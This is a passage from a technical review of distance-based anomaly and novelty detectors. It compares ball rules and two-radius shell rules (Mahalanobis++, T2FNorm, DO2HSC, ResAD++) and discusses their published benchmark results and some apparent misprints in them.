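the number of features, whether or not the features are Gaussian. For SwinV2-B this is 1,024. Typical normal images are thus a long way from their class means, and the threshold has to be wide enough to let them in. The zero vector passes if just one of the 1,000 class means is closer to the origin than that threshold, in the rescaled units.

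The shared covariance makes the problem worse. In SwinV2-B, the average feature norm and the spread differ strongly from class to class. A single matrix averages over these differences, so distances come out too small for classes with little spread and too large for classes that vary a lot. Normal images with long vectors then account for much of the 5% of false alarms allowed, which pushes the threshold outwards, and the rule misses more novel images with short vectors. The false alarms on SwinV2-B are indeed uneven, coming from only 634 of the 1,000 classes.

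The remedy in *Mahalanobis++* is to divide every feature vector by its norm before computing the means, the covariance and the scores. All vectors then have length 1, and only their directions differ. With a single centre and ordinary distance, the effect is easy to write down:

$$\|\hat z-c\|^2 = 1+\|c\|^2-2\,\hat z^\top c.$$

The distance now depends only on the angle between the input's vector and the centre, so weak features can no longer bring an input closer. The Mahalanobis version also weights the directions differently, but it too ignores the original length.

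With the threshold set to accept 95% of normal images, normalisation lowered the average miss rate over 44 classifiers and five novel datasets from 42.5% to 34.9%. On NINCO alone, the rate fell from 53.8% to 42.9%. Normalisation improved the results for 41 of the 44 classifiers. With CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, as the normal data, it also lowered the average miss rate over eight classifiers from 52.5% to 44.1%.

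Normalising also makes the classes more alike in their spread, so the shared covariance fits them better, and the whole gain can't be attributed to correcting misses caused by short vectors. On SwinV2-B, a measure of how far the class variances depart from the shared one fell from 0.26 to 0.12 after normalising, and the false alarms then came from 728 classes. The rescaling experiment is better evidence of the effect of short vectors, because it changes only the length of the novel vectors, but it shows what would happen if novel images had much shorter vectors, and most natural ones may not.

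### Novel inputs beneath the sphere

T2FNorm, a training method from Regmi and colleagues, makes the lengths differ much more. It scales every feature vector to the same length before the last layer, both during training and when classifying a new image, but it uses the original length to detect whether the image is novel.

The reasoning is that training teaches the network to build strong features from familiar patterns, so normal inputs end up on or near a sphere. Novel inputs lack those patterns and should fall well inside it. Regmi and colleagues measured average feature norms in a ResNet-18, a fairly small convolutional network, with CIFAR-10 as the normal data.

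| Training method | Normal images | Novel images | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 6.16 | 5.43 | 1.13 |
| LogitNorm (normalises the output scores) | 1.90 | 0.69 | 2.83 |
| T2FNorm (normalises the features) | 0.90 | 0.15 | 6.01 |

With T2FNorm, the vectors for normal inputs were six times as long as those for novel inputs. In the ordinary classifier they were only 13% longer, so the mechanism was weak without T2FNorm's training method. The T2FNorm loss is computed after the vectors are normalised, so it does not push their original norms towards 1, and the sphere near that radius is an observed by-product of the training.

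Regmi and colleagues use confidence-based scores, which count short vectors as unfamiliar. With the simplest such score, the highest class probability, the average miss rate at a 5% false-alarm rate was 53.4% for the ordinary classifier and 19.7% for T2FNorm. When they also normalised the features before scoring, T2FNorm's miss rate rose to 48.7%, whereas normalising at the scoring stage helped in *Mahalanobis++*. The two results are compatible because length carries useful information in T2FNorm and the confidence score uses it correctly, while the Mahalanobis score often counts unfamiliar inputs with short vectors as familiar.

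A ball rule on the T2FNorm features would probably do very badly. With the centre at the origin, novel vectors would be 0.15 away on average and normal ones 0.90. Moving the centre to the mean of the normal vectors would not necessarily help. If the ten CIFAR-10 classes pointed in ten perpendicular directions and every normal vector had length 0.90, the mean would have a norm of $0.90/\sqrt{10}\approx0.28$, and every normal vector would be about 0.85 from it. A novel vector of length 0.15 would be at most 0.43 from the mean, so the detector would score it as more familiar than every normal input.

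The right angles are an assumption of this calculation, and Regmi and colleagues did not test a ball rule. Their experiments also used only small images. But the calculation shows that novel inputs can separate cleanly from normal ones and still lie in the middle of the ball.

### Novel graphs closer to the centre

All these networks are classifiers trained on class labels. For encoders trained with a one-class loss, the direct observations come mainly from Zhang and colleagues, who worked with graphs. Besides the COX2 graphs near the centre of their one-ball detector, they plot a similar case from MUTAG, a benchmark of 188 molecules. There the anomalous graphs lie inside the accepted region and closer to the centre than other, normal graphs.

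Both observations come from pictures without counts, and the test sets are small. Zhang and colleagues train on 80% of the normal graphs and test on the rest plus an equal number of anomalous ones, which leaves about 26 or 50 test graphs for MUTAG, depending on which class counts as normal. Anomalies near the centre were also the exception on MUTAG. The one-ball detector reached an average AUROC of 0.88 and 0.81 on the two classes, so in most pairs of one normal and one anomalous graph, the anomalous one was farther from the centre.

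Some of the AUROC values in the same paper are stronger evidence than the pictures. They fall below 0.5, which means that a novel graph is closer to the centre than a normal one more often than not. Zhang and colleagues ran Deep SVDD on features from InfoGraph, a method that learns graph features without labels, and tested it on DD, a benchmark of 1,178 protein graphs in two classes. With class 0 as normal, the mean AUROC over ten runs was 0.39, with a standard deviation of 0.04. With class 1 as normal, it was 0.65.

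In both cases, graphs from class 1 tended to lie closer to the centre than graphs from class 0, even when the detector had trained only on class 0. The distance seems to depend more on some property of the graphs themselves than on their familiarity. Size is one candidate, because many graph networks sum the features of all the nodes, which tends to give larger graphs longer vectors. Zhang and colleagues do not test this explanation.

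They test a change in scale by leaving out the step that gives the features of their own one-ball detector equal spread. Without this rescaling, the detector's AUROC on DD was 0.40 with class 0 as normal and 0.69 with class 1, almost the same lopsided pattern as before. With rescaling, the two values rose to 0.71 and 0.76. On one class of COLLAB, a benchmark of scientific collaboration networks, rescaling raised the AUROC from 0.49 to 0.88. The novel graphs were fairly easy to tell apart from the normal ones, but without rescaling, a few directions with a large spread probably dominated the distance and hid the difference.

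### What decides where a novel input lands

Classifiers with the same architecture can behave very differently. The miss rates below are for NINCO at a 5% false-alarm rate, with the Mahalanobis score from *Mahalanobis++* computed on both the original and the normalised features. ViT-B16 is a vision transformer, and "augreg" is a carefully tuned mix of data augmentation and regularisation.

| Classifier | Original features | Normalised features |
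|---|---|---|
| SwinV2-B | 58.2% | 31.3% |
| ViT-B16, augreg | 31.3% | 35.7% |
| ViT-B16, augreg2 | 69.8% | 45.9% |
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 69.9% | 61.0% |
| ResNet-50, supervised contrastive training | 98.3% | 59.6% |

The two transformers have the same architecture and started from the same pre-trained weights, but the last training stage used different learning rates and augmentations. The augreg version's feature norms vary little and do not correlate with the anomaly score. The augreg2 version classifies ImageNet slightly better, but its norms vary strongly and it misses more than twice as many novel images. *Mahalanobis++* does not explain why the augreg recipe has this effect.

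The two ResNets show that the training loss affects detection. Contrastive training teaches a network to place images of one class close together and other images farther away. The contrastively trained ResNet-50 missed 98.3% of the novel images, more than the 95% that random scoring would miss. After normalisation, the two networks performed almost equally well, so most of the gap between them came from vector length or the poor covariance fit that goes with it.

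The kind of unfamiliar input matters at least as much as the network. *Mahalanobis++* also uses 17 sets of synthetic images, such as noise and black or single-coloured pictures, which ought to be easy to detect. These images vary so little that they often produce weak activations throughout the network. A detector fails on a set if it misses at least 10% of the images. The Mahalanobis detector failed on 10 of the 17 sets with SwinV2-B and on 14 with a CLIP-trained transformer. After normalisation, it failed on none with either network.

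Natural photographs of unknown things behave differently. In several of the classifiers, NINCO images tended to have longer feature vectors than ImageNet images. An unfamiliar animal still has fur and eyes, and it can activate the corresponding features more strongly than a familiar one does. *Mahalanobis++* notes that earlier reports of shorter vectors for novel images relied mostly on simple networks and heavy over-training. The explanation based on missing patterns therefore fits blank and noisy images well but doesn't hold for all novel inputs.

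Unusually long feature vectors can also cause errors. Cook and colleagues fitted a normalising flow, a network that estimates probability density, to the features of trained classifiers. They warn that a perfectly clear picture of a cat could get a low density, and so raise a false alarm, merely because its feature vector is unusually long. Normalising the features, which discards their length, helped them most with very different novel data, such as house numbers against CIFAR-10. In *Mahalanobis++* the average gain was larger for the novel datasets closest to ImageNet, 9.6 percentage points against 6.1 for the more distant ones. The benefit of discarding length evidently depends on the score and the encoder as well as on how different the novel data are.

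The variety of the normal data also affects how well vector length identifies novel inputs. Zhu and He (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Based on Subspace Projection of High-Dimensional Features*, used the feature norm alone as a score, with short vectors counting as novel. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data, its AUROC on three sets of novel images was between 0.95 and 0.97. With CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes, the AUROC was 0.77 to 0.79, and at a 5% false-alarm rate the norm missed almost 90% of the novel images.

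Zhu and He suggest that a network extracts the features of its normal data less well when it must learn more classes. Their results show that the features still contained the information that was no longer in the norm. They measured the angle between each feature vector and the subspace spanned by the next layer's weights. This angle doesn't depend on the vector's length, and with CIFAR-100 as the normal data, it alone reached an AUROC of about 0.93 on the same novel images.

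## The shell rule: adding an inner radius

A shell rule accepts an input only if its distance from the centre lies between an inner and an outer radius. It therefore flags an input exactly at the centre. The simplest shell rule needs no new training.

### Cutting both tails

The ball rule sets a trained detector's threshold at the 50th largest of 1,000 held-out normal distances and flags any new distance above it, which gives a false-alarm chance of 50/1,001. An operator could instead flag distances below the 10th smallest or above the 40th largest. A new normal input can take any of 1,001 places in the ranking, and 10 + 40 of them now raise an alarm, so the chance is still 50/1,001. The true false-alarm rate also varies between held-out sets exactly as it did for the ball rule.

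The drawback of adding an inner radius is a larger outer radius. Suppose the normal features follow a standard Gaussian in 100 dimensions, so their distances from the centre are about 10. Two groups of novel inputs have the same mean as the normal features, but one has a variance of 1.2 in every direction and the other has 0.8. Their typical distances are 10.9 and 8.9, respectively. The chi-squared distribution gives the share of each group that the detector catches.

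| False alarms inside / outside | Accepted distances | Caught, variance 1.2 | Caught, variance 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% / 5% (ball rule) | below 11.15 | 38% | under 0.1% |
| 1% / 4% | 8.37 to 11.23 | 34% | 19% |
| 2.5% / 2.5% | 8.62 to 11.38 | 28% | 32% |
| 5% / 0% | above 8.83 | under 1% | 45% |

Moving 1% of the false alarms inside the inner radius lowers detection by 4 percentage points on the wider group and raises it by 19 on the tighter one. An even split lowers detection by 10 points on the wider group. The best split depends on where novel inputs land, which the operator can't learn from the normal data. The ball rule is best against anomalies spread uniformly over the ball.

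The operator can also flag anything closer to the centre than the smallest of the 1,000 held-out distances. The chance that this inner cut flags a familiar input is only 1/1,001. In the 100-dimensional example, the inner radius is about 7.9, and the outer radius moves from 11.15 to 11.16. The detector then catches anything that lands near the centre, but it catches only about 5% of the group with variance 0.8, because most of that group lies outside the inner radius.

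The inner radius works because, in high dimensions, almost no normal inputs lie near the centre. With a single Gaussian feature, the innermost 1% of normal inputs all lie within 0.013 of the centre. Flagging them produces as many false alarms as a 1% cut in 100 dimensions but catches almost no unfamiliar inputs.

### Training an encoder for the shell

Cutting both tails uses the distances the encoder already produces. Zhang and colleagues instead train the encoder to put normal inputs into a shell. They call this method Deep Orthogonal Bi-Hypersphere Compression (DO2HSC). Its starting point comes from its one-ball counterpart, DOHSC.

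Training starts with an autoencoder, as in Deep SVDD. A projection layer then transforms the encoder's features so that distance treats all directions alike. For a batch of $b$ inputs, let $Z$ be the matrix with one feature vector per row. Singular value decomposition factors it as

$$Z = U\Lambda V^\top,$$

where the columns of $V$ are perpendicular directions in feature space and the diagonal matrix $\Lambda$ records how strongly the batch extends along each one. The layer keeps the $k$ strongest directions and divides the features along each by its singular value:

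$$\tilde Z = Z\,V_k\Lambda_k^{-1}, \qquad \tilde Z^\top \tilde Z = I.$$

If the features have mean zero, the projected features are uncorrelated and have equal variance. If the layer also keeps every direction, the squared length of a projected vector is its squared Mahalanobis distance divided by $b$. The layer therefore applies during training the rescaling that other detectors apply afterwards. Zhang and colleagues considered penalizing departures from $\tilde Z^\top\tilde Z=I$ instead, but rejected this because they thought it was not very effective and would add another setting to tune.

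DO2HSC then goes through four steps.

1. It sets the centre $c$ to the mean of the features and keeps it fixed.
2. It trains the encoder for a while with the one-ball loss, the mean squared distance from $c$. This warm-up lasts 50 passes through the data for images and tables and five for graphs.
3. It takes the distances $d_i$ of the training inputs and sets the inner radius $r_{\min}$ to their $\nu$ quantile and the outer radius $r_{\max}$ to their $1-\nu$ quantile. With $\nu=0.01$, 98% of the training inputs lie between the two.
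4. It fixes both radii and continues training with a new loss, for 200 passes on images and tables and 500 on graphs.

The new loss is the batch average of

$$\max(d_i, r_{\max}) - \min(d_i, r_{\min}),$$

plus the usual weight decay. It is easier to read in the equivalent form

$$(r_{\max}-r_{\min}) + \max(0,\,d_i-r_{\max}) + \max(0,\,r_{\min}-d_i).$$

The first term is constant. The others measure how far an input lies outside the outer radius or inside the inner one. With radii of 8.38 and 11.60, an input at distance 10 contributes the minimum, 3.22. An input at distance 12 contributes 3.62, and one at distance 8 contributes 3.60.

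An input inside the interval contributes no gradient, because moving it slightly doesn't change the loss. With $\nu=0.01$, the distance loss therefore starts by acting on only the 2% of training inputs outside the radii, and the warm-up has already mostly arranged the features. With a larger $\nu$, the loss acts on more inputs from the start. Zhang and colleagues considered values up to 0.3 for images and tables, which leaves 60% of the training inputs outside the interval at first.

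The radii come from training distances computed while the encoder is still changing, so an operator still has to set the final thresholds from held-out distances.

### Solutions that satisfy the loss and detect nothing

Deep SVDD can collapse by mapping every input to the centre. The shell loss penalises that solution, but the encoder can still map every input to a single point whose distance from the centre is between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$. Each $d_i$ then lies inside the interval, so the loss reaches its minimum and the detector accepts every input.

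The projection layer in DO2HSC blocks this particular collapse. Since $\tilde Z^\top\tilde Z=I$, the squared entries of $\tilde Z$ add up to $k$, so the mean squared length of a projected vector is $k/b$. The mean vector of the batch has a squared length of at most $1/b$. It follows that the mean squared distance of the batch from *any* fixed point is at least

$$\frac{k-1}{b}.$$

For the graph experiments, which use $k=8$, at least seven eighths of the mean squared length remains as spread. The algorithm recomputes the projection for every batch, so if the encoder shrinks its features, the projection scales them back up and the constraint still holds. But the projection also scales up any small differences that remain, whether or not they help detection.

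A less extreme failure is still possible, in which the encoder gives every output the same length and varies only the direction. Normal inputs could then spread evenly over a sphere around the centre, which satisfies both the projection constraint and the shell loss. Novel inputs would land on the same sphere, so no rule based on distance could separate them. Training on normal data alone does not penalise this, because it includes no novel inputs.

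Such a solution is less likely in practice because training starts from an autoencoder that has learned to preserve information about its inputs, and the loss changes little once most of them lie in the shell. For graphs, Zhang and colleagues also add a term that increases the mutual information between the features of a graph's nodes and those of the whole graph, which discourages features that don't depend on the input. None of this guarantees that novel inputs will fall outside the shell.

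### A score that depends on the midpoint

To compare detectors by AUROC, a shell rule needs a single anomaly score that rises on both sides. DO2HSC uses the product

$$s = (d-r_{\max})(d-r_{\min}),$$

which is negative between the radii, zero on them and positive elsewhere. Write $m=(r_{\min}+r_{\max})/2$ for the midpoint. Multiplying out gives

$$s = (d-m)^2 - \left(\frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{2}\right)^2.$$

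The last term is the same for every input, so the ranking depends only on how far $d$ is from $m$. Once the encoder is trained, two shells with the same midpoint have the same AUROC, even if one is ten times as wide. The AUROC therefore measures whether $d$ tends to be closer to $m$ for normal inputs than for novel ones, not whether the two radii are well placed.

This also limits what $\nu$ can do directly. In the simulated 100-dimensional Gaussian, widening the tails from 1% to 25% moves the midpoint only from 9.99 to 9.96. Yet on the MUTAG molecules, raising $\nu$ from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered DO2HSC's mean AUROC from 0.91 to 0.68, although results varied a lot between runs, with standard deviations of 0.06 and 0.12. The shell's width can't have caused that drop at the scoring stage, so the different radii probably led to a different encoder.

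At the centre, $d=0$ and the score is $r_{\min}r_{\max}$, the same as at distance $r_{\min}+r_{\max}$. In 100 dimensions, with radii of 8.38 and 11.60, the centre is therefore scored as equally anomalous to a point about 20 away, twice the usual distance. This is the highest score an input inside the inner radius can get, whereas the score outside the shell keeps rising with distance.

The symmetry is reasonable when normal distances form a narrow, roughly symmetric peak, but not when many normal inputs lie close to the centre. For a single Gaussian feature, the 1% and 99% quantiles of the distance are 0.01 and 2.59 standard deviations, so the midpoint is 1.30. An input at the mean, where normal inputs are most common, then gets about the same anomaly score as one 2.6 standard deviations away.

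A threshold on the product score also fixes how the false alarms split between the two sides. It accepts distances within some range on either side of $m$, so if normal distances have a long outer tail, most false alarms come from that tail. Two separate quantile cuts let the operator choose the split. To keep a single score, the operator could compute the share of held-out distances below the new distance and the share above it, and use the smaller of the two. That score treats the median as the most familiar distance and doesn't assume symmetry.

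### Outliers near the centre in 16 dimensions

Zhang and colleagues motivate the shell with a 16-dimensional simulation that shows both its benefit and its drawback. The simulation has three groups of outliers: 1,000 points with variance 0.1, 500 with variance 1, and 2,000 with variance 5. The settings are simple enough that we can calculate how many outliers each rule would catch.

For the group with variance 0.1, each coordinate has an expected square of $0.1+\tfrac13$, since the coordinates of the group's mean are random numbers between 0 and 1, whose squares average one third. The expected squared distance is therefore

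$$16\left(0.1+\tfrac13\right)\approx 6.9.$$

Normal samples have a mean squared distance of 16. Their 1% and 5% quantiles are 5.8 and 8.0, so the outliers lie right in the inner tail. If the group's mean vector $\mu$ has its expected squared length of 5.3, the outliers' squared distances have a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{2\cdot16\cdot0.1^2+4\cdot0.1\cdot5.3}\approx1.57.$$

Under a normal approximation, a 1% inner cut catches about 24% of the group and a 5% inner cut about 74%, while the ball rule catches almost none.

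These figures depend heavily on where the group's mean falls. The squared length of $\mu$ varies from draw to draw with a standard deviation of about 1.2.

| Squared length of $\mu$ | Caught by a 1% inner cut | Caught by a 5% inner cut |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1 (one standard deviation below average) | 52% | 94% |
| 5.3 (average) | 24% | 74% |
| 6.5 (one standard deviation above average) | 9% | 46% |

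If the target false-alarm rate is 5%, the 5% cut also leaves no room for an outer threshold, so the detector would miss nearly all of the other two groups. The ball rule catches about 23% of the group with variance 1, and splitting the 5% into 1% inside and 4% outside lowers that to about 20%. Both rules catch more than 99% of the group with variance 5.

The same trade-off appears in the ranking. With the radii at the 1% and 99% quantiles, their midpoint is 4.03. If we treat the distances as roughly Gaussian and again use the average length for $\mu$, we get these approximate AUROC values.

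| Outlier group | Distance from the centre | Product score |
|---|---|---|
| Variance 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.94 |
| Variance 1 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Variance 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| All 3,500 outliers | 0.68 | 0.92 |

The product score turns an almost perfectly wrong ranking of the first group into a good one, but it makes the ranking of the middle group noticeably worse. Many outliers in the middle group are only slightly farther out than normal samples, and the score now rates a normal sample slightly closer in than usual as equally unusual. The overall gain is large because the simulation puts 1,000 outliers near the centre and only 500 in the middle group. It would be much smaller if those numbers were reversed.

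### Using labelled anomalies to keep the shell selective

A few known anomalies might stop an encoder from mapping everything into the shell if normal data alone can't. Yao and colleagues use known anomalies to train ResAD++, a detector that learns from one collection of industrial images and then inspects kinds of object that weren't in it. The detector needs a few normal photographs of each new kind of object as a reference. For every patch of an image, it finds the most similar patch in the reference photographs and subtracts that patch's features. The differences, called residual features, are small for normal patches of any object, so the detector can use the origin as a common centre.

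A small network then pushes the normal residual features into a shell. Its loss uses a smoothed distance $D=\sqrt{\|z\|^2+1}-1$ from the origin. With $g(s)=e^{s}\log(1+e^{s})$, the loss for one normal feature vector is

$$\frac1t\Big[g(D-R_{\max})+g(R_{\min}-D)\Big],$$

where $t$ is a constant. Yao and colleagues derive it from the log barrier, a standard device in optimisation that approximates a hard limit with a penalty that rises steeply near it. An ordinary log barrier is undefined beyond the limit, so they replace it with a smooth function that still gives a gradient there.

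The result behaves differently from the DO2HSC loss. The function $g$ is increasing and convex, so the sum has a single minimum, exactly halfway between the two radii, rather than a flat interval. The loss also doesn't rise sharply at either radius, because $g$ changes gradually over distances of about 1, while a shell with an outer radius of 0.4 is only 0.004 wide. The loss is about 100 times as steep at $D=0.2$ as at the edge of the shell. In effect, it pulls all normal features smoothly towards one radius.

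Yao and colleagues warn that with this loss alone, the network may simply map all features to the shell. They therefore add a term for the labelled anomalies in the training images:

$$\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^{M}\|x'_j-x_j\|.$$

Here $x_j$ is the residual feature vector of an anomalous patch before the small network and $x'_j$ is the vector after it. The term keeps the anomalies where they were, so they stay out of the shell only if they started outside it. Averages from MVTecAD, a collection of product photographs, suggest that many do. The average absolute value of a residual feature there was 0.077 for normal patches and 0.392 for anomalous ones. The outer radius is the smaller of 0.4 and the largest distance among the labelled anomalies.

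Leaving the extra term out of a version of ResAD++ without its later refinements lowered the image-level AUROC on MVTecAD from 0.893 to 0.780. Yao and colleagues also found that, without the term, results deteriorated rapidly after a certain amount of training. This is consistent with the concern that a network trained only on normal data can satisfy a shell loss without learning anything useful, although the term also gives the network information about real defects that a one-class detector would not have.

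ResAD++ has two radii, but it makes its decisions with a normalizing flow trained on both normal and anomalous patches, not with a shell rule. It computes two anomaly scores for each patch. One falls as the estimated density under the normal model rises. The other is the probability that the patch is anomalous, computed by comparing the densities under a normal and an anomalous model. ResAD++ averages the two and uses the highest value in the image as the image's score. It therefore flags a patch whose features land near the origin only if the flow gives it a high score. A high score is plausible there, since the flow trains on normal features from a thin shell, but the inner radius doesn't ensure it.

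*Interpretable Maximum Margin Deep Anomaly Detection* also combines two concentric spheres with a few labelled anomalies, but for a different purpose. Normal inputs should lie inside a sphere of radius $R$, and anomalies outside a larger one of radius $\sqrt{R^2+\rho^2}$. The loss contains the terms

$$\max(0,\,d^2-R^2) \quad\text{and}\quad \max(0,\,R^2+\rho^2-d^2)$$

for normal and anomalous training inputs respectively, along with terms that shrink $R$ and widen the gap. The encoder can't satisfy this loss by mapping all inputs to one point, because the anomalies would then be on the wrong side.

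The decision boundary is a single sphere midway between the two spheres. With $R=2$ and $\rho^2=5$, the two spheres have radii 2 and 3, so the boundary should be at 2.5. The published formula for the boundary adds $R^2$ where this description requires $R$, which would give 4.5. The detector accepts everything inside the boundary, including the centre, so this is a ball rule with a margin. Training on labelled anomalies can make the encoder push similar inputs outwards, but the detector still accepts a new kind of anomaly that the encoder places near the centre.

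### Filling the accepted region

One could train the encoder to fill the empty middle instead of excluding it with an inner radius. Xiao and colleagues do this with Restricted Generative Projection, which trains the encoder so that normal features follow a simple target distribution chosen in advance.

They consider four targets: a Gaussian cut off at a maximum distance, a uniform distribution inside a ball, a uniform distribution between two concentric spheres, and a uniform distribution on the surface of one sphere. Training compares a batch of feature vectors $z$ with random samples $y$ from the target, using the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

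$$\text{MMD}^2 = \overline{k(z,z')}+\overline{k(y,y')}-2\,\overline{k(z,y)}.$$

The bars denote averages over pairs of different points, and $k$ measures similarity, for example $k(a,b)=e^{-\gamma\|a-b\|^2}$. If the two distributions match, features are on average as similar to target samples as they are to each other, and the expression is close to zero. If the encoder maps all inputs to one point while the target samples are spread out, the MMD is large. Matching the whole distribution therefore rules out this collapse, which the shell loss permits.

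Xiao and colleagues point out that an encoder trained only to match the target distribution may map *any* data to it, and so lose the ability to tell normal inputs from novel ones. They add a decoder and penalize errors in reconstructing the normal inputs from their features. The penalty's weight $\lambda$ has to be large enough to preserve the main information. As in DO2HSC, the hope is that an encoder that preserves what distinguishes normal inputs will treat novel ones differently.

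Filling a ball also helps less as the number of features $d$ grows. For a uniform distribution in a ball of radius $r$, the share of samples within distance $q$ of the centre is $(q/r)^d$. In 100 dimensions, 99% of the samples lie beyond $0.955r$, so the encoder can match the target perfectly and still leave no training points in the middle. In two dimensions, 25% of the samples lie within half the radius and 1% within a tenth of it, so training points do fill the middle.

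The dimension also affects the score. For features between two spheres, Xiao and colleagues use the same product as DO2HSC, but with the target's radii in place of the training quantiles. If the target has 32 dimensions and an inner radius half the outer radius $r$, the product gives its lowest anomaly score at $0.75r$. However, half of the target samples lie beyond $0.979r$, and only about 0.01% lie within $0.75r$. A novel input at $0.75r$ would therefore score as more familiar than nearly all the normal ones. Quantile radii avoid this because they are based on the distances of normal inputs.

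When the target lies on a single sphere, the score is the distance to the sphere's surface, $\big|\|z\|-r\big|$. This score ranks inputs in the same order as the DO2HSC product when the product's midpoint is $r$. Xiao and colleagues caution that such scores give clear boundaries only if the features match the target exactly, which real training doesn't achieve. An operator can still set both thresholds from held-out distances, which doesn't require an exact match.

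## What the second radius adds on image, table and graph benchmarks

DO2HSC, the shell detector, scores higher than Deep SVDD in every comparison that Zhang and colleagues report. But DO2HSC adds both an inner radius and a projection layer that gives all feature directions equal spread. DOHSC, the one-ball detector from the same paper, has the same projection layer, so comparing DO2HSC with DOHSC is a better test of what the inner radius adds.

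Even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the inner radius. DO2HSC trains with a different loss, so the two methods learn different encoders. It also trains for longer on images and tables, because it adds a warm-up to the 200 passes that DOHSC gets in total. Any difference in their results therefore combines the effects of training and of the two-sided score.

### Images and tables

The image tests follow the protocol that Ruff and colleagues used for Deep SVDD, with one class as normal and the other nine as novel. The AUROC values below are averages over the ten classes. Results for the two tables of medical records are F1 scores, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged records that are anomalous) and recall (the share of anomalous records that the detector flags).

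| Dataset and measure | Deep SVDD | DOHSC | DO2HSC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, mean AUROC | 0.648 | 0.766 | 0.777 |
| Fashion-MNIST, mean AUROC | 0.874 | 0.906 | 0.919 |
| Thyroid, F1 | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Arrhythmia, F1 | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.74 |

On CIFAR-10, DOHSC achieves about nine tenths of DO2HSC's improvement over Deep SVDD. DO2HSC does better than DOHSC on nine of the ten classes, by between 0.004 for dogs and 0.032 for cats, and worse by 0.001 on frogs. Both methods beat the newest competitor in the comparison, PLAD, which averages 0.751. PLAD is a 2022 method that trains a classifier to recognise slightly perturbed normal images.

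If the encoder and the rest of the ranking stayed the same, a gain of 0.011 in AUROC would mean that about 1% of the novel CIFAR-10 images lay in the empty middle, much closer to the centre than any normal image. The ball rule ranks such images as the most familiar of all, while the two-sided score ranks them as highly anomalous. If they made up a share $p$ of the novel images, the AUROC would therefore rise by $p$. The true share could be larger, because the two-sided score also makes some other novel images look more familiar.

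On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothing, DO2HSC has the higher AUROC on six of the ten classes. Pullovers account for 60% of the total gain, with AUROC rising from 0.801 to 0.877. For shirts, it falls from 0.818 to 0.802, and for dresses and sneakers the two methods are practically equal.

The standard deviation reported for the Thyroid result, 0.59, can't be right. Ten scores between 0 and 1 can't have a standard deviation above 0.53, and with a mean of 0.98 the limit is below 0.1. The figure is probably a misprint, perhaps a percentage that nobody converted, so the spread between runs is unknown. For Arrhythmia, the standard deviations are 0.03 for DOHSC and 0.02 for DO2HSC, so variation between runs would not easily explain the gain of 0.04.

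High dimension is also an unlikely reason for the gain on Thyroid. Each record has six measurements, so the feature vectors can vary in at most six dimensions. In a six-dimensional standard Gaussian, the 1% quantile of the distance from the centre is only 0.23 times the 99% quantile, so the points don't form a thin shell. The middle may still have been empty for another reason, since Xiao and colleagues found a large hole when they mapped the same dataset to two dimensions.

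### Thirteen graph comparisons

For graphs, Zhang and colleagues use six datasets and treat each class in turn as normal. The two not yet introduced are ER_MD, with 446 molecular graphs, and IMDB-Binary, with 1,000 graphs of actors who appeared in films together. The table gives the mean AUROC and standard deviation over ten runs. The last column is the gain divided by its standard error, $\sqrt{(s_1^2+s_2^2)/10}$, where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the two standard deviations. A value below about 2 could easily come from variation between runs.

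| Dataset, normal class | DOHSC | DO2HSC | Gain | Gain ÷ standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLLAB, 0 | 0.919 ± 0.046 | 0.939 ± 0.003 | 0.021 | 1.4 |
| COLLAB, 1 | 0.976 ± 0.003 | 0.984 ± 0.012 | 0.008 | 2.2 |
| COLLAB, 2 | 0.883 ± 0.025 | 0.884 ± 0.012 | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| MUTAG, 0 | 0.882 ± 0.043 | 0.909 ± 0.061 | 0.027 | 1.1 |
| MUTAG, 1 | 0.812 ± 0.028 | 0.825 ± 0.079 | 0.014 | 0.5 |
| ER_MD, 0 | 0.662 ± 0.031 | 0.687 ± 0.023 | 0.025 | 2.0 |
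| ER_MD, 1 | 0.518 ± 0.079 | 0.735 ± 0.016 | 0.217 | 8.5 |
| COX2, 0 | 0.626 ± 0.033 | 0.633 ± 0.029 | 0.007 | 0.5 |
| COX2, 1 | 0.681 ± 0.017 | 0.692 ± 0.043 | 0.012 | 0.8 |
| DD, 0 | 0.708 ± 0.019 | 0.732 ± 0.019 | 0.024 | 2.8 |
| DD, 1 | 0.758 ± 0.015 | 0.765 ± 0.032 | 0.007 | 0.6 |
| IMDB-Binary, 0 | 0.716 ± 0.060 | 0.755 ± 0.039 | 0.039 | 1.7 |
| IMDB-Binary, 1 | 0.771 ± 0.005 | 0.774 ± 0.050 | 0.003 | 0.2 |

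DO2HSC is ahead in all 13 comparisons, which is unlikely to be due to chance if the comparisons were fair and independent. But most of the gains are small, with a median of 0.014, and only four exceed twice their standard error.

The gain on ER_MD with class 1 as normal is by far the largest, but it depends heavily on the conditions. Without the step that gives the features equal spread, the gain is 0.190. Without the loss term that ties the features of a graph's nodes to those of the whole graph, it is 0.096, mostly because DOHSC then scores higher, at 0.647. In another experiment, with ten normal graphs for every anomalous one, DOHSC reaches 0.918 and DO2HSC 0.938, a gain of only 0.019.

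The last result is odd. The expected AUROC doesn't depend on the ratio of normal to anomalous graphs, so changing the ratio from 1:1 to 10:1 shouldn't take DOHSC from near chance to 0.918. The small test set may explain this. If the split was otherwise the same, it contained about 36 normal graphs and only three or four anomalies, and the result would depend on which anomalies those were. DO2HSC was ahead in all six settings of this experiment, by between 0.014 and 0.084.

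The protein graphs in DD give better evidence that the second radius works as intended. As noted earlier, DOHSC without equal spread scores below chance when class 0 is normal, with an AUROC of 0.403. An inner radius should help here, and DO2HSC reaches 0.731 under the same condition. Reversing DOHSC's ranking would give 0.597, so the rest of the improvement must come from the shape of the two-sided score or from the different encoder.

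Over the ten settings outside COLLAB, the second radius adds 0.11 on average without equal spread and about 0.04 with it, so the two remedies seem to overlap. Rescaling may keep novel inputs away from the centre, where a second radius would otherwise be needed to flag them.

### A percentile that should not matter

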